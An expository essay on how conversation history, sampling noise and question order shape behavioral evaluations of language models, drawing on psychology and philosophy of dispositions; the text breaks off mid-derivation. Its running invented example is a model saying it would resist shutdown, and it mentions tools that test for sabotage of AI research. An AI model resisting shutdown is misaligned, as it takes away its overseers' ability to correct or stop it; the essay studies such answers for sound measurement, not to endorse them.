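# Stable dispositions and conversational drift in behavioral evaluations of language models

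## How earlier conversation enters a model's answer

A large language model is a program that continues text. It uses the text it receives to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and a chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude builds an answer by picking tokens from those probabilities one at a time. To learn what a model values, or how it would act in a situation nobody would stage for real, researchers run behavioral evaluations, in which they give the model questions and test scenarios and record its responses. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) note in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* that both safety evaluators and journalists use models' answers to questions such as whether they mind being shut down.

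A model's weights and its context together determine the probability of each answer it could give. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The context is all the text available to the model when it answers, including any earlier conversation. When an evaluator treats an answer as evidence about the model, that answer reflects both, and after a long conversation it may depend heavily on the context.

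### What the model receives at each turn

A model's weights stay fixed while people chat with it, though a developer may later train a new version on those chats.

A model can follow a conversation because the earlier messages are sent to it again with each new one. OpenAI describes each text-generation request to its models as "independent and stateless", so a developer who wants a second turn has to send the first turn along with it. The first request holds one message. The second holds that message, the model's answer and the new message, and by the user's fifth question the model receives nine messages. OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, also offer to keep the conversation on their servers, so that the developer sends only what is new. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes a trial version of this service in which a thread expires five minutes after its last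 request. Even when the conversation is stored this way, the earlier text still goes into the model, and OpenAI bills for all of it again at every turn.

A model's "memory" of a chat is therefore text in its context. Anthropic's *Context windows* calls this "working memory", as distinct from the model's training data. The context also includes text the user didn't write. Most products begin it with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the developer. In Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a walk-through of its coding assistant Claude Code, the system prompt takes up about 4,200 tokens that the user never sees.

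The model does not always receive the whole transcript. Some chat interfaces drop the oldest turns when space runs out. Several older Claude models lose the private reasoning they wrote before earlier answers, while newer ones keep it. Very long conversations may also go through compaction. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a version in which the model writes a summary once the input passes a threshold (150,000 tokens by default), and the system then discards everything before the summary. Forty turns of ordinary chat would rarely reach that threshold, though a long working session with tools might. An evaluator who wants to reproduce an answer needs a record of what the model received, which can differ from what was on the screen.

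Models can also use text from earlier chats. With memory switched on, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Claude saves topics while the user chats and carries them into later conversations. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists this feature as on by default for individual plans, and Syracuse University reports that it became available to all users in March 2026. Claude Code also loads its own notes from previous sessions. All of these features add text to the model's context without changing its weights.

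When a person repeats a question in a new chat, the model may still draw on stored memories of earlier conversations. Even a "temporary" chat in ChatGPT can use existing memories unless the user selects the Unpersonalized option before it starts. A cold condition, meaning a new context with no conversation history or stored memory, takes some care to set up in a consumer app but is close to the default in the developer interface.

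### Notation

Write x for a question and y for a possible answer. Then p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y when someone asks x alone, and p(y | x, c) is the probability of the same answer to the same question after a conversation history c. The weights are the same in both expressions, as is the system prompt, so neither appears in the notation. Since the model produces an answer token by token, the second quantity is a product over the tokens y₁, y₂, … of the answer:

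$$p(y \mid x, c) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, c, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Each token depends on the question, on the history and on the part of the answer that the model has already written.

The two probabilities can differ even when c has nothing to do with x. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context*, Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues (2025) gave six models 198 graduate-level science questions, first alone and then after 4,000 to 64,000 tokens of earlier conversation. Here y is the correct choice among four. GPT-4o, now an old model, chose correctly 52.4% of the time when the question came alone and 45.3% of the time after about 4,000 tokens of unrelated chat between other people and other models. Claude Haiku's accuracy barely changed, from 36.5% alone to 35.2% after 64,000 tokens.

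The largest drop in the experiment was in Gemini Flash's accuracy on chemistry questions. It fell from 47.6% to 12.8% after a long run of questions on law, history and similar subjects, when the instructions on how to answer appeared only at the very top. Guessing would give 25%, so the model had probably stopped answering in the required format rather than forgotten chemistry. When the researchers repeated the instructions just before the question, accuracy rose back to 43.8%. A gap between p(y | x) and p(y | x, c) shows that the earlier conversation affected the answer, but it does not show how.

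The comparison also assumes that x makes sense by itself, but in real conversations it often doesn't. Tannenbaum (2026), in *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, examined 8,133 conversations between people and chatbots and looked for explicit elements of a request, such as a budget, a correction or a demand for evidence. In 50.3% of the commercial conversations and 44.8% of those from a public research collection, the user had stated at least one such element earlier and left it out of the final message. Removing the history from a message like "Which one would you pick?" therefore also changes the question. Tannenbaum did not measure how the history affects the answers, and notes that this would require rerunning each final message both with and without it.

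### Sampling and retest noise

p(y | x, c) is a probability, and a single answer is one draw from it. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. If the model gives token i a raw score zᵢ, then at temperature T the chance of picking that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If a model is choosing between only two tokens and one scores a point higher than the other, it picks the higher-scoring token 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches 0, that share approaches 100%.

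In theory, a model at temperature 0 always picks the most probable token, so identical requests should produce identical texts. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports 80 different texts from 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0 for a text about the physicist Richard Feynman. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", and further splits followed. The main cause is the load on the server, which changes how many requests it processes together. That number affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers up, and so the rounding. With software that removes this dependence, all 1,000 texts were identical. The rounding differences are tiny, but once they change a token, that token becomes part of the context for everything after it. An early chance difference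 in a long conversation can spread in the same way.

Retest noise is the variation that appears when the same model gets the identical context several times. It is large for single questions about a model's character or feelings. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 models each answered three questionnaire items twice, under identical prompts, and the two answers matched exactly in only 70.5% of the usable pairs. Plisiecki and colleagues repeated 58 items with 41 models after eight months, at temperature 1, with each item in its own context. Across models, the first and second answers to an item correlated at 0.56 on average, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Items that appeared twice within the original data collection had correlated at about 0.53, so nearly all of the disagreement seems to be retest noise rather than change over the eight months.

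Averaging removes most of it. If one item has reliability r, the standard Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of k similar items together:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With r = 0.53, a twelve-item scale reaches a reliability of 0.93. Plisiecki and colleagues' 24-item scales correlated at 0.93 over the eight months, and the questionnaire scales in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) agreed across independent runs at 0.965 or higher. These figures measure how well a questionnaire distinguishes between models. When a statement is about resisting shutdown, what matters is how likely a particular model is to repeat it, which they don't measure.

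Running everything at temperature 0 is a poor way to deal with noise. Plisiecki and colleagues explain that repeated items would then return the same answer by construction, making the noise impossible to estimate, while users would still encounter it because they normally get sampled answers. Repeatability can also mislead when the context stays fixed. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) defines test-retest reliability as the share of forced choices that a model makes the same way when it gets them again three to four weeks later. A model can score high on this and still change its choice when the story around the dilemma changes. Repeating an identical context measures only noise, so a model that gives the same answer twenty times out of twenty after history c might give a different one after any other history.

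### Kinds of behavioral evaluation

In a single-turn evaluation, every question gets a fresh context. Plisiecki and colleagues sent 22,140 separate requests in one round of testing so that no item could influence the next. This method is cheap to run and easy to repeat, but it estimates p(y | x) and gives no information about p(y | x, c), where c is the earlier conversation.

A researcher has to supply a conversation history, and one option is to write it in advance. Anthropic's documentation notes that the earlier assistant turns in a request need not come from Claude, which makes scripted multi-turn evaluation possible. Every model can get the same history c, word for word, and the researcher can change one line and run it again. Hankache and colleagues built their histories from existing material, including chats by three older open models. The drawback is that the model has to continue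 from words it never produced. If the script has the assistant confess a fear of death at turn 12, the answer at turn 40 partly reflects the scriptwriter's choices.

A simulated-user evaluation lets the conversation develop. In Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, an automated agent simulates the user and the environment over many turns, and a separate judge model scores the transcript. Anthropic has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models tend to sabotage AI research. The conversations are closer to real use than a script, but each run produces its own history, and the model under test writes half of it. This makes the effects of weights and context harder to separate, because a model that tends to talk about its own existence will steer more conversations to that topic.

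Anthropic presents Petri as a way to explore a model's behavior and find new problems, and pairs it with Bloom, a tool for measuring known problems. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a researcher specifies a behavior and gets back its frequency and severity across many automatically generated scenarios. An exploratory run can produce a single alarming transcript, which is not enough to show how often the behavior occurs.

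### Forty turns in

In an invented case, a user and a model talk philosophy for forty turns, twenty each. They start with the ship of Theseus and whether a person survives teleportation. Around the middle, the user asks whether anything that has projects also has a reason to go on existing, and the model calls the argument fairly persuasive. By turn 35 they are discussing whether the model has projects. Then the user asks, "If your developers decided to shut you down tonight, would you resist?" The model says it would. The user posts the exchange, and within a day people are citing it as proof that the model wants to survive.

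Call the forty turns c, the shutdown question x and the reply y. At least five explanations fit the transcript equally well.

- The model has a stable tendency to say this, one that its trained weights fix. In that case p(y | x) is already high, and forty turns of philosophy made little difference.
- The preceding questions produced the answer. The model had just agreed that projects give a reason to go on existing, and "yes" was the consistent thing to say next. With other questions in those places, it would have said no.
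- The model drifted. No single turn was decisive, but its answers moved a little at a time as the conversation grew, and by turn 40 it was far from where it began.
- It was chance. Even after this exact history the model would nearly always say no, and the user happened to get one of the rare draws.
- Somebody selected the transcript. Thousands of people have conversations like this one, and nobody posts the version in which the model says that it would accept the decision.

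Several of these can be true together. Suppose the model says it would resist once in 1,000 times when the question comes alone, and once in 50 times after forty turns of philosophy, as in c. If n people each ask once, and each has probability p of getting that answer, the probability that at least one of them gets it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 100 people, this is about 10% if they ask in a fresh chat and about 87% if they ask after the forty turns, although the model would still say no in about 98 of every 100 of the longer conversations.

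## What counts as a stable disposition

The model in the forty-turn example says it would resist shutdown 1 time in 1,000 when the question is asked alone, and 1 time in 50 after the philosophical discussion. The same weights produce both rates. A disposition is a tendency, fixed by the trained weights, to behave in a certain way under stated conditions, so whether the model has a stable disposition to say this depends on which conditions are meant. The term "stable disposition" has three candidate meanings.

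- Cold behavior is what the model does in the cold condition. This is p(y | x).
- Average behavior is what it does across a stated mix of contexts. If q(c) is the share of cases with history c, this is the sum of q(c) · p(y | x, c) over all histories.
- The full profile is the whole function from contexts to behavior, which assigns a probability p(y | x, c) to every history c.

The full profile determines the other two. Cold behavior is its value when the history is empty, and average behavior is a weighted mean of its values. There are too many possible histories to measure a full profile, so researchers estimate rates for a few kinds of context that they think matter.

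Suppose the same model also plays a rebellious ship's computer in users' stories, and in that role it answers the shutdown question with defiance 60% of the time. Two companies offer this model in different products, with these invented figures:

| Context of the shutdown question | Chance of "I would resist" | Share of cases in a general assistant | Share of cases in a fiction app |
|---|---|---|---|
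| Asked alone | 0.1% | 90% | 30% |
| After forty turns of philosophy | 2% | 9% | 20% |
| While playing the ship's computer | 60% | 1% | 50% |
| Average | | 0.87% | 30.4% |

The model almost never says that it would resist when asked with no prior conversation, so testing only that case would suggest it has almost no disposition to say so. It occasionally says so after a conversation about philosophy and usually does when playing the role. Its average rate is therefore near zero in the assistant app but considerable in the fiction app, although the weights are identical. An average means little without the mix of contexts behind it. The full profile gives the rate in each context, and it is stable if repeated measurements produce the same rates.

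A second model that gave the defiant answer 0.87% of the time in every context would match the first model's average behavior in the assistant. But it would be almost nine times as likely to give that answer without any setup, and it would rarely give it when playing a ship's computer.

### Traits and situations in people

Psychologists have had much the same dispute about people. An older view held that a trait raises or lowers a behavior in every situation, so a conscientious person acts more conscientiously than others in the classroom, the library and the dormitory. From the 1920s on, studies repeatedly found that people's rank order on a behavior changed a great deal between situations. Researchers usually responded by averaging each person's behavior over many situations, which gives a reliable score, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts.

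*A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) objects that this treats all variation between situations as error. Its evidence comes from a six-week summer camp, where observers watched children aged 7 to 13 for an average of 167 hours each. The observers recorded how each child behaved in five situations: when a peer teased them or approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised them, warned them or gave them a time-out. The researchers then expressed each child's rate of a behavior relative to the norm for that situation. This removes whatever the children had in common, such as any general tendency to be more aggressive when teased than when praised.

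If only noise remained after that step, a child's pattern in one sample of occasions would not resemble the pattern in another. On average the two patterns correlated at 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for prosocial talk. One child was far more aggressive than the others after a warning from an adult, and less aggressive than average when a peer was friendly. Another was most aggressive when a peer was friendly. Mischel and Shoda call such patterns if-then profiles. They compare averages to climate, since knowing that San Francisco is cooler than Los Angeles is useful but isn't enough to forecast the weather. The correlations are modest, and the one for prosocial talk is close to zero, so the profiles are real but only partly consistent from one sample to another.

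An if-then profile corresponds to the full profile of a model. *Whole trait theory* (Fleeson and Jayawickreme, 2015) describes something closer to average behavior, with the variation around the average included. It treats a trait as a density distribution of states, where a state is, for example, how extraverted a person is acting at a given moment. An extravert's typical level is high, and they still have quiet hours. A distribution of states would distinguish the two models above, since one model's rate varies widely around 0.87% and the other's doesn't vary. But it doesn't show which situation produced which state. If two kinds of context are equally common, swapping their rates changes the if-then profile but not the distribution.

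### Level, situation and noise

Latent state-trait theory is a statistical approach that splits each measurement into a stable part, a part due to the occasion, and error. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, draw on it and on whole trait theory for a study of simulated people, and write behavior as

$$Y = \tau + s(X) + \varepsilon$$

Y is the observed behavior, such as a model's rating from 0 to 10 of how strongly it would resist shutdown. The stable level is τ. X is the situation, which for a model is the context, and s(X) is how much that situation raises or lowers the rating. The last term, ε, is noise, which for a model is retest noise.

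Suppose the ratings, averaged over many repeats, are 1 when the question comes alone, 3 after the philosophy and 8 in the role of the ship's computer. The equation does not determine τ until someone chooses a zero point for s(X), because adding a point to τ and subtracting one from s(X) in every context leaves Y unchanged. If s(X) is zero when the question comes alone, τ is 1 and the philosophy adds 2. If s(X) averages zero over the general assistant's mix of contexts, τ is 1.25. If it averages zero over the fiction app's mix, τ is 4.9. The full profile, τ + s(X), is the same in every case, so two researchers can report different "stable levels" for one model and still agree about everything it does.

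*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the situational term is specific to one person in one context. Part of a response to a situation is common to nearly everyone, and the rest is specific to the individual. This distinction matters for models too, because almost any capable model will probably write a defiant ship's computer when a story calls for one. The share of variation due to each term has to be measured. Among 1,667 Reddit users, Harry and colleagues attribute about 74% of the variation to differences within the same person, including noise.

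A model's scores can be steady in a neutral setting and still shift with the situation. In *PTCBench*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a standard personality questionnaire to four models and two agent systems, all now old. Scores barely changed across five runs under neutral conditions. But when the prompt described a location such as a campus or a vehicle, Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores for openness and extraversion rose by up to 10 points on a scale that ends at 60. However, the prompts told the model to take the situation into account, with lines such as "You have recently experienced job loss", so some of the change is probably the model playing a person in that situation.

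### Where the comparison with people fails

A child at camp can be teased for the first time only once, so psychologists have to treat different teasings as the same situation and count any differences between them as noise. An evaluator can send a model the identical context 1,000 times, with no answer affecting the next, and so measure ε directly. The evaluator can then change one line of the conversation history and repeat the measurement.

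Many copies of a model can run at once. Asking 1,000 copies one question each is the same experiment as asking one copy 1,000 times from a fresh start. Both give a large sample of answers from a single subject, so treating those answers like a survey of 1,000 people would be a mistake.

A model with its memory features off does not change between chats, whatever people tell it, whereas a camper who returns the next summer is a year older. The model's τ can change abruptly when the developer releases new weights, perhaps under the same product name.

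### Finks and masks

Philosophers have worked on dispositions for about a century, mostly with examples like glass, wire and poison. On the simplest theory, the conditional analysis, a thing is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if and only if it would give r were it to undergo s. For example, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out the standard counterexamples to this analysis.

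C. B. Martin imagined a device, called a fink, that makes a dead electrical wire live whenever a conductor touches it. In reverse, the device makes a live wire go dead at the first touch. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, calls a disposition finkish if it would vanish as soon as someone tested it. Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird described a different kind of case, in which packing material keeps a glass from breaking even though the glass is still fragile. Johnston calls the packing a mask, and Bird calls it an antidote. In another kind of case, called a mimic, an object breaks when struck even though it isn't fragile. An example is a styrofoam dish struck within earshot of someone who hates the sound enough to tear the dish apart.

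*Antidotes all the way down?* (Bird, 2004) distinguishes finks from antidotes by what each interferes with. An object manifests a disposition when the disposition's basis in the object acts together with suitable surroundings. A fink removes the basis, while an antidote makes the surroundings unsuitable. A model's dispositions have their basis in its weights, which conversation doesn't change, so no conversation can be a fink for them. A service that swapped in another model whenever someone mentioned shutdown, by contrast, would be a fink. A conversation can still mask a disposition or mimic one, and it is often hard to tell which it has done.

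### Three hard cases

In the first case, a model accepts shutdown whenever anyone asks during the first thirty turns, but reliably says it would resist after thirty turns of pressure. Its cold behavior is to accept, and its average behavior depends on how many users keep up the pressure that long. One could say that the model has a disposition to accept shutdown, which sustained pressure masks. But Lewis points out that dispositions can take time to manifest, as charge, tiny cracks or vexation build up, so one could equally say that the model has a disposition to resist, which takes thirty turns of pressure to appear. Both descriptions predict the same answers at every turn. The full profile is the better summary here because it records those answers without requiring a choice between the descriptions.

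A model might answer "resist" half the time and "accept" half the time, at random, when asked the same question cold. The conditional analysis handles this case badly, because it is false that the model would say "resist" if asked and also false that it would say "accept". Philosophers also allow for probabilistic dispositions, in which an object has a fixed chance of responding, so the model's 50% chance of saying "resist" may be stable even though its individual answers vary. Another model might always say "resist" after some histories and always "accept" after others. If the two kinds of history are equally common, both models average 50%, but the variation is all random (ε) in the first model and all due to the history (s(X)) in the second.

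David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases, which allows dispositions to come in degrees. This is close to average behavior and has the same weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such proportions are hard to make sense of when there are infinitely many possible cases and some count for more than others. Evaluators avoid the problem of infinite cases by specifying a particular q(c), but they then have to defend that choice.

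The third model has a trained disclaimer. Asked cold, it replies that as an AI it has no preferences about shutdown. After twenty turns of relaxed conversation the disclaimer disappears, and it says it would resist. One reading is that the tendency was there all along behind a mask. Bird has a close parallel in an irascible man who thinks anger is a sin and bites his tongue. He is irascible throughout and only blocks the display. (If he took a fast-acting drug that made him placid, it would be a fink.)

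In *Unfinkable dispositions*, Handfield argues for the opposite verdict when the interference is built into the object. If a sorcerer waits beside a glass, ready to turn it to rubber when something strikes it, the glass is still fragile. But if the sorcerer has enchanted the glass beforehand so that it turns itself to rubber, then in Handfield's view it is not fragile. Training puts the disclaimer into the weights, so by this argument the model has no disposition, even a hidden one, to say it would resist when asked with no prior conversation. A disclaimer that came from a system prompt or an outside filter would only mask such a disposition.

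Several philosophers dispute Handfield's claim, but an evaluator can proceed without resolving the dispute. Both sides can accept that the model gives one answer at the start of a conversation and another after twenty relaxed turns. They can also agree to test whether the topic of those turns matters. If talk about gardening removes the disclaimer and brings out "resist" as often as talk about survival does, it becomes more plausible that the tendency was already there. If only talk about survival does so, the conversation probably supplied the answer.

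### Is drift itself a disposition?

If the weights fix how a model responds to every context, they also fix how it drifts. The argument has four premises:

1. A disposition is a tendency, which the trained weights fix, to behave in a certain way under stated conditions.
2. "After thirty turns of pressure from a user" is a stated condition.
3. The weights stay the same throughout the conversation, so they fix the probability of each answer the model gives after such a history.
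4. Some models reliably change their answers under this condition.

These models therefore have a disposition to drift. Lewis considers a related view, on which a thing with a finkish disposition has a compound disposition, made up of a tendency to respond in some way embedded in a further tendency to lose the first. He rejects this view for a glass that a sorcerer stands ready to protect, because the protection comes from outside the glass. The view fits a drifting model rather well, because both tendencies are in the model's weights.

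The objection is that this would make every answer the expression of a disposition, since every answer a model gives comes from its weights in some context. If a user writes "Repeat after me: I would resist shutdown" and the model repeats the sentence, then it has a disposition to say so under that condition. There would be no distinction left between dispositions and mere effects of the conversation.

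The best reply is to treat every answer as evidence of some disposition and ask which one. Obeying "repeat after me" is a disposition too, but it has nothing to do with shutdown. A tendency to say "resist" whenever anyone asks and a tendency to say it after thirty turns of pressure lead to different predictions about a fresh chat. The difference between a stable disposition and conversational drift is then how much the answer depends on the conversational context c.

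The reply works only if the condition is specific enough to test and general enough to recur. "The model accepts shutdown under normal conditions" can't be tested if any conversation that changes the model's answer counts as abnormal. A condition that consists of one exact transcript supports predictions only about that transcript. Mischel and Shoda faced the same problem at the camp. They described situations by features such as teasing or praise, because a child's behavior during woodworking, however stable, would predict little about what the child did in other activities.

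### Recent definitions of propensities

AI researchers increasingly use the word "propensity" for this kind of tendency. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) define propensities as systematic tendencies in a model's behavior, such as biases, stylistic preferences, personality-like traits or value alignment. They criticize the common practice of reporting one overall rate, partly because that rate depends on the benchmark's mix of situations, which is the same problem average behavior has when nobody states q(c).

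Their alternative gives each model a position θ on a scale, and each test item a band of positions that lead to success:

$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises from 0 to 1 as z grows. The first σ is small when θ is below the lower limit b_l, and the second is small when θ is above the upper limit b_u. The number a sets how sharp the edges are, and A scales the curve so that its peak is 1. Unlike a capability, where more is never worse, a propensity can cause failure when there is too much or too little of it. One item offers $10 for certain, $30 with a 50% chance or $500 with a 1% chance. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so a reckless model fails by choosing the 1% chance of $500 and an overcautious one by choosing the certain $10. The researchers estimate θ as the value that makes a model's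 pattern of successes and failures most probable.

They tested this by prompting models from six families to lean one way or the other on four propensities, including risk aversion and a preference for red over blue. The method could measure how far each propensity had shifted, and estimates from one benchmark predicted behavior on held-out tasks. This is good evidence that θ measures something beyond one set of questions. But the prompts changed θ without changing the weights, so each estimate describes a model together with its prompt.

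*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) extends the approach to 28 propensities, from risk aversion to the need for power. It informally defines a propensity as what a system tends to do, as distinct from a capability, which is what it can do. The release contains scoring guides and 8,376 test items, but no estimates for any particular model. The band of levels stored for each item is still rough. When a second model judged each item afresh, its band matched the stored one exactly in 30.5% of cases and came within one level at both ends in 83.2%. Items for each propensity cover ten settings, such as financial advice and cybersecurity, so a score averages over subject matter. A score from separate single questions would not show whether the propensity changes over a long conversation.

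### The model, the instance and the persona

A disposition also has to belong to something, and there are three candidates. The model is the weights, which millions of people may be using at once. An instance is a single running conversation, made up of the weights and everything in the context so far. A persona is the character that the text portrays, such as a ship's computer or the default assistant.

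An experiment can give different results for a model and for a system built on it. In Yu and colleagues' tests, some descriptions of locations lowered GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness score, typically by about 2 points. When the researchers ran the agent software AutoGen on GPT-4o-mini, the score fell by nearly 20 points in several locations. The difference must come from what the software adds around the model. Anyone reporting that "GPT-4o-mini becomes less conscientious at work" would need to specify whether they mean the model alone or the model running in AutoGen.

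Lewis holds that exact duplicates, under the same laws of nature, have the same dispositions. Copies of a model's weights are duplicates, so they share all their dispositions. Two instances with different conversation histories are not duplicates, so their dispositions may differ. Lewis also considers a person looking at a yellow disc. One can attribute the disposition to produce a sensation of yellow to the disc, the person or the pair, and the choice usually doesn't matter. It does matter for a model and a conversation, because the next user gets the same weights but not the conversation history.

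Romero and colleagues note that AI researchers often confuse personas with personality. A persona is a bundle of attributes, such as those of a middle-aged grocery executive who bowls, and personality influences how a system expresses it. The ship's computer's defiance belongs to the character, while the model's own disposition is to write such a character defiantly when a story needs one. If every other model does the same, the 60% rate reveals little about this one. The default assistant is harder to separate from the model, because training shapes that character and the model usually answers as that character in a cold test.

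The user who posted the forty-turn exchange attributed the answer to the model, but it came from one instance of the model. Sending the same forty turns again would only recreate that instance.

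## When the order of questions changes the answers

Suppose an evaluator wants to ask a model whether anything with projects has a reason to go on existing, and whether the model itself would accept or resist a shutdown. Listing "resist" before "accept" changes the order of the options, which is part of the shutdown question x. Asking about shutdown before projects changes the order of the items, which affects the conversation history c but not x. Asking each question in a fresh context removes any effect of item order, but the options still have to appear in some order.

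### The order of the options

In survey research, a primacy effect is a tendency to favor options near the top of a list, and a recency effect is a tendency to favor those near the end. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models questions from the American Community Survey and found, among other biases, that the models tended to choose whichever answer was labeled "A". When they randomized the order of the answers to cancel such biases, models of all sizes chose almost uniformly at random. Earlier researchers had used surveys like this to determine which social group a model best represents, but these results suggest that a model mostly resembles whichever group's answers are most evenly spread.

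Other tests found that models tend to choose options near the end of the list. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, cites a study by Rupprecht and colleagues that ran 334,800 interviews with 18 models and found this recency bias in almost all of them. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved a model's average response by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is most of a step on a five-point scale. The model had only 3.5 billion weights, and its small size may explain part of the effect. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023) reports that reversing the options on personality tests changed the scores of ChatGPT and Llama 2, and cites studies in which the same reversal made no difference to people's scores.

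### Clinton and Gore in 1997

The order of items affects people too. In September 1997 the polling firm Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and asked the same about Al Gore. Half of them heard the Clinton question first and half heard the Gore question first. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, give the shares who said yes:

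| | Question came first | Question came second | Order effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% | +7 points |
| Gore | 68% | 60% | −8 points |

With about 500 people in each half, the standard error of each difference is roughly 3 points, so chance alone would rarely produce effects this large. Gore led by 18 points in answers to the first question and by 3 points in answers to the second.

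This is an assimilation effect, in which the order of two questions brings their answers closer together. Order can also push answers apart, which is called a contrast effect. Pew Research Center's *question order* describes an example from an October 2003 poll. In that poll, 37% of respondents favored legal agreements for gay and lesbian couples when they hadn't first been asked about marriage, and 45% did when they had, probably because the agreements seemed more modest by comparison.

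Each person in the Gallup poll answered the questions in only one order, so the effect is a difference between two groups of people. With a language model, however, researchers can ask the questions in both orders, beginning from the same starting point each time.

### Running both orders on one model

Kang did this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, and 18 pairs of yes-or-no questions. Ten pairs came from old surveys, three were copies of those with the names changed, and five were new. For each pair, the procedure was:

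1. Ask question 1 and read off the probability the model gives to each of its two answers.
2. Write each possible answer into the conversation in turn, as if the model had given it. This creates two histories.
3. Ask question 2 after each history and read off the probabilities again.
4. Repeat all of this with question 2 first.

The survey questions used the letters A and B as answer labels, so Kang ran them twice, with the letters swapped the second time, and averaged the results. In the notation used so far, the probability of answering a to question 1 and then b to question 2 is

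$$p_{12}(a, b) = p(a \mid x_1)\; p(b \mid x_2, c), \qquad c = (x_1, a)$$

An evaluator who writes both answers into the history can measure how the model responds after an answer it would almost never give. Multiplying the answer probabilities from two questions asked separately would miss the effect of the history entirely.

One of the old survey pairs produced these results:

| Order | Yes to both | One yes, one no | No to both |
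|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 first | 38.7% | 0% | 61.3% |
| Question 2 first | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The second answer always matched the first, so the model said yes to question 2 in 38.7% of cases when that question came second, but never when it came first. The 38.7% is an average over the two labelings. The chance of a yes to question 1 works out to about 68% with one labeling and about 9% with the letters swapped.

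Most of the probabilities Kang measured were close to 0 or 1. Kang calls a pair saturated if one answer has a probability above 99% at more than half of the points measured, and 17 of the 18 pairs met that definition. When Kang told the model to answer as a survey respondent in the year of the original poll, 7 of the 8 pairs tested were still saturated.

This matters because many researchers read a model's token probabilities as poll results. In the Gallup poll, 68% means that about 340 of 500 people said yes, so it measures how opinion differs between people. A model that says yes with probability 0.999 is one respondent with a nearly fixed answer. If reversing the questions turns 0.999 into 0.001, one respondent has changed its answer, but the result looks like an order effect of almost 100 points, far larger than any in a human poll. If the conversation history instead lowers the probability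 from 0.99999 to 0.999, the odds of a no rise about a hundredfold, but the apparent order effect is only about a tenth of a percentage point. Sampling the model more often wouldn't help, because the extra answers would come from the same respondent. Kang suggests mixing personas or models instead, which would at least vary the respondents.

Kang studied only one small model and doesn't generalize from it, but saturation does seem to be common. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, gave 22 open models pairs of questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. When the 19 models trained to follow instructions got the second question alone, they gave their answer a probability of at least 99% in about two thirds of the pairs analyzed.

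Armstrong avoids the problem by measuring changes in log-odds, which are still detectable when a probability is close to 0 or 1. The results include both assimilation and contrast. Answering yes rather than no to the first question made a yes to the second more likely in 12% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model. The 12% came from the model that Kang tested, with a system prompt describing an opinion survey. With a prompt describing a helpful assistant, the figure for the same model was 81%. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model's first answer will make a consistent second answer more likely, and can't correct for order effects by subtracting a standard amount.

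### The QQ equality

Wang and Busemeyer proposed a theory of order effects that borrows its mathematics from quantum physics. Answering a question changes a person's state of mind, much as measuring a particle changes the particle, and the next answer comes from the changed state. The theory makes an exact prediction, the QQ (quantum question) equality:

$$p_{12}(\text{yes},\text{no}) + p_{12}(\text{no},\text{yes}) = p_{21}(\text{yes},\text{no}) + p_{21}(\text{no},\text{yes})$$

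The two answers should disagree equally often whichever question comes first. Kang puts the rate of disagreement in the Clinton–Gore poll at 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other, and notes that the equality held closely across 72 datasets, most of them national surveys. This regularity suggests a possible test of whether a model answers questions the way people do.

Data can pass the test even when question order affects the answers. The Clinton–Gore poll passes, and so does Kang's pair with the 38.7-point effect, where the answers never disagree in either order. Passing also doesn't show that anything like the quantum theory explains the answers. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (2015) gives an example of data that satisfy the equality but violate other equations that the simplest version of the theory requires.

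Plain copying passes too. Suppose a respondent repeats the previous answer with probability r and otherwise answers as if the question came first. If p₁ and p₂ are the chances of a yes to each question when it comes first, the chance of disagreement is

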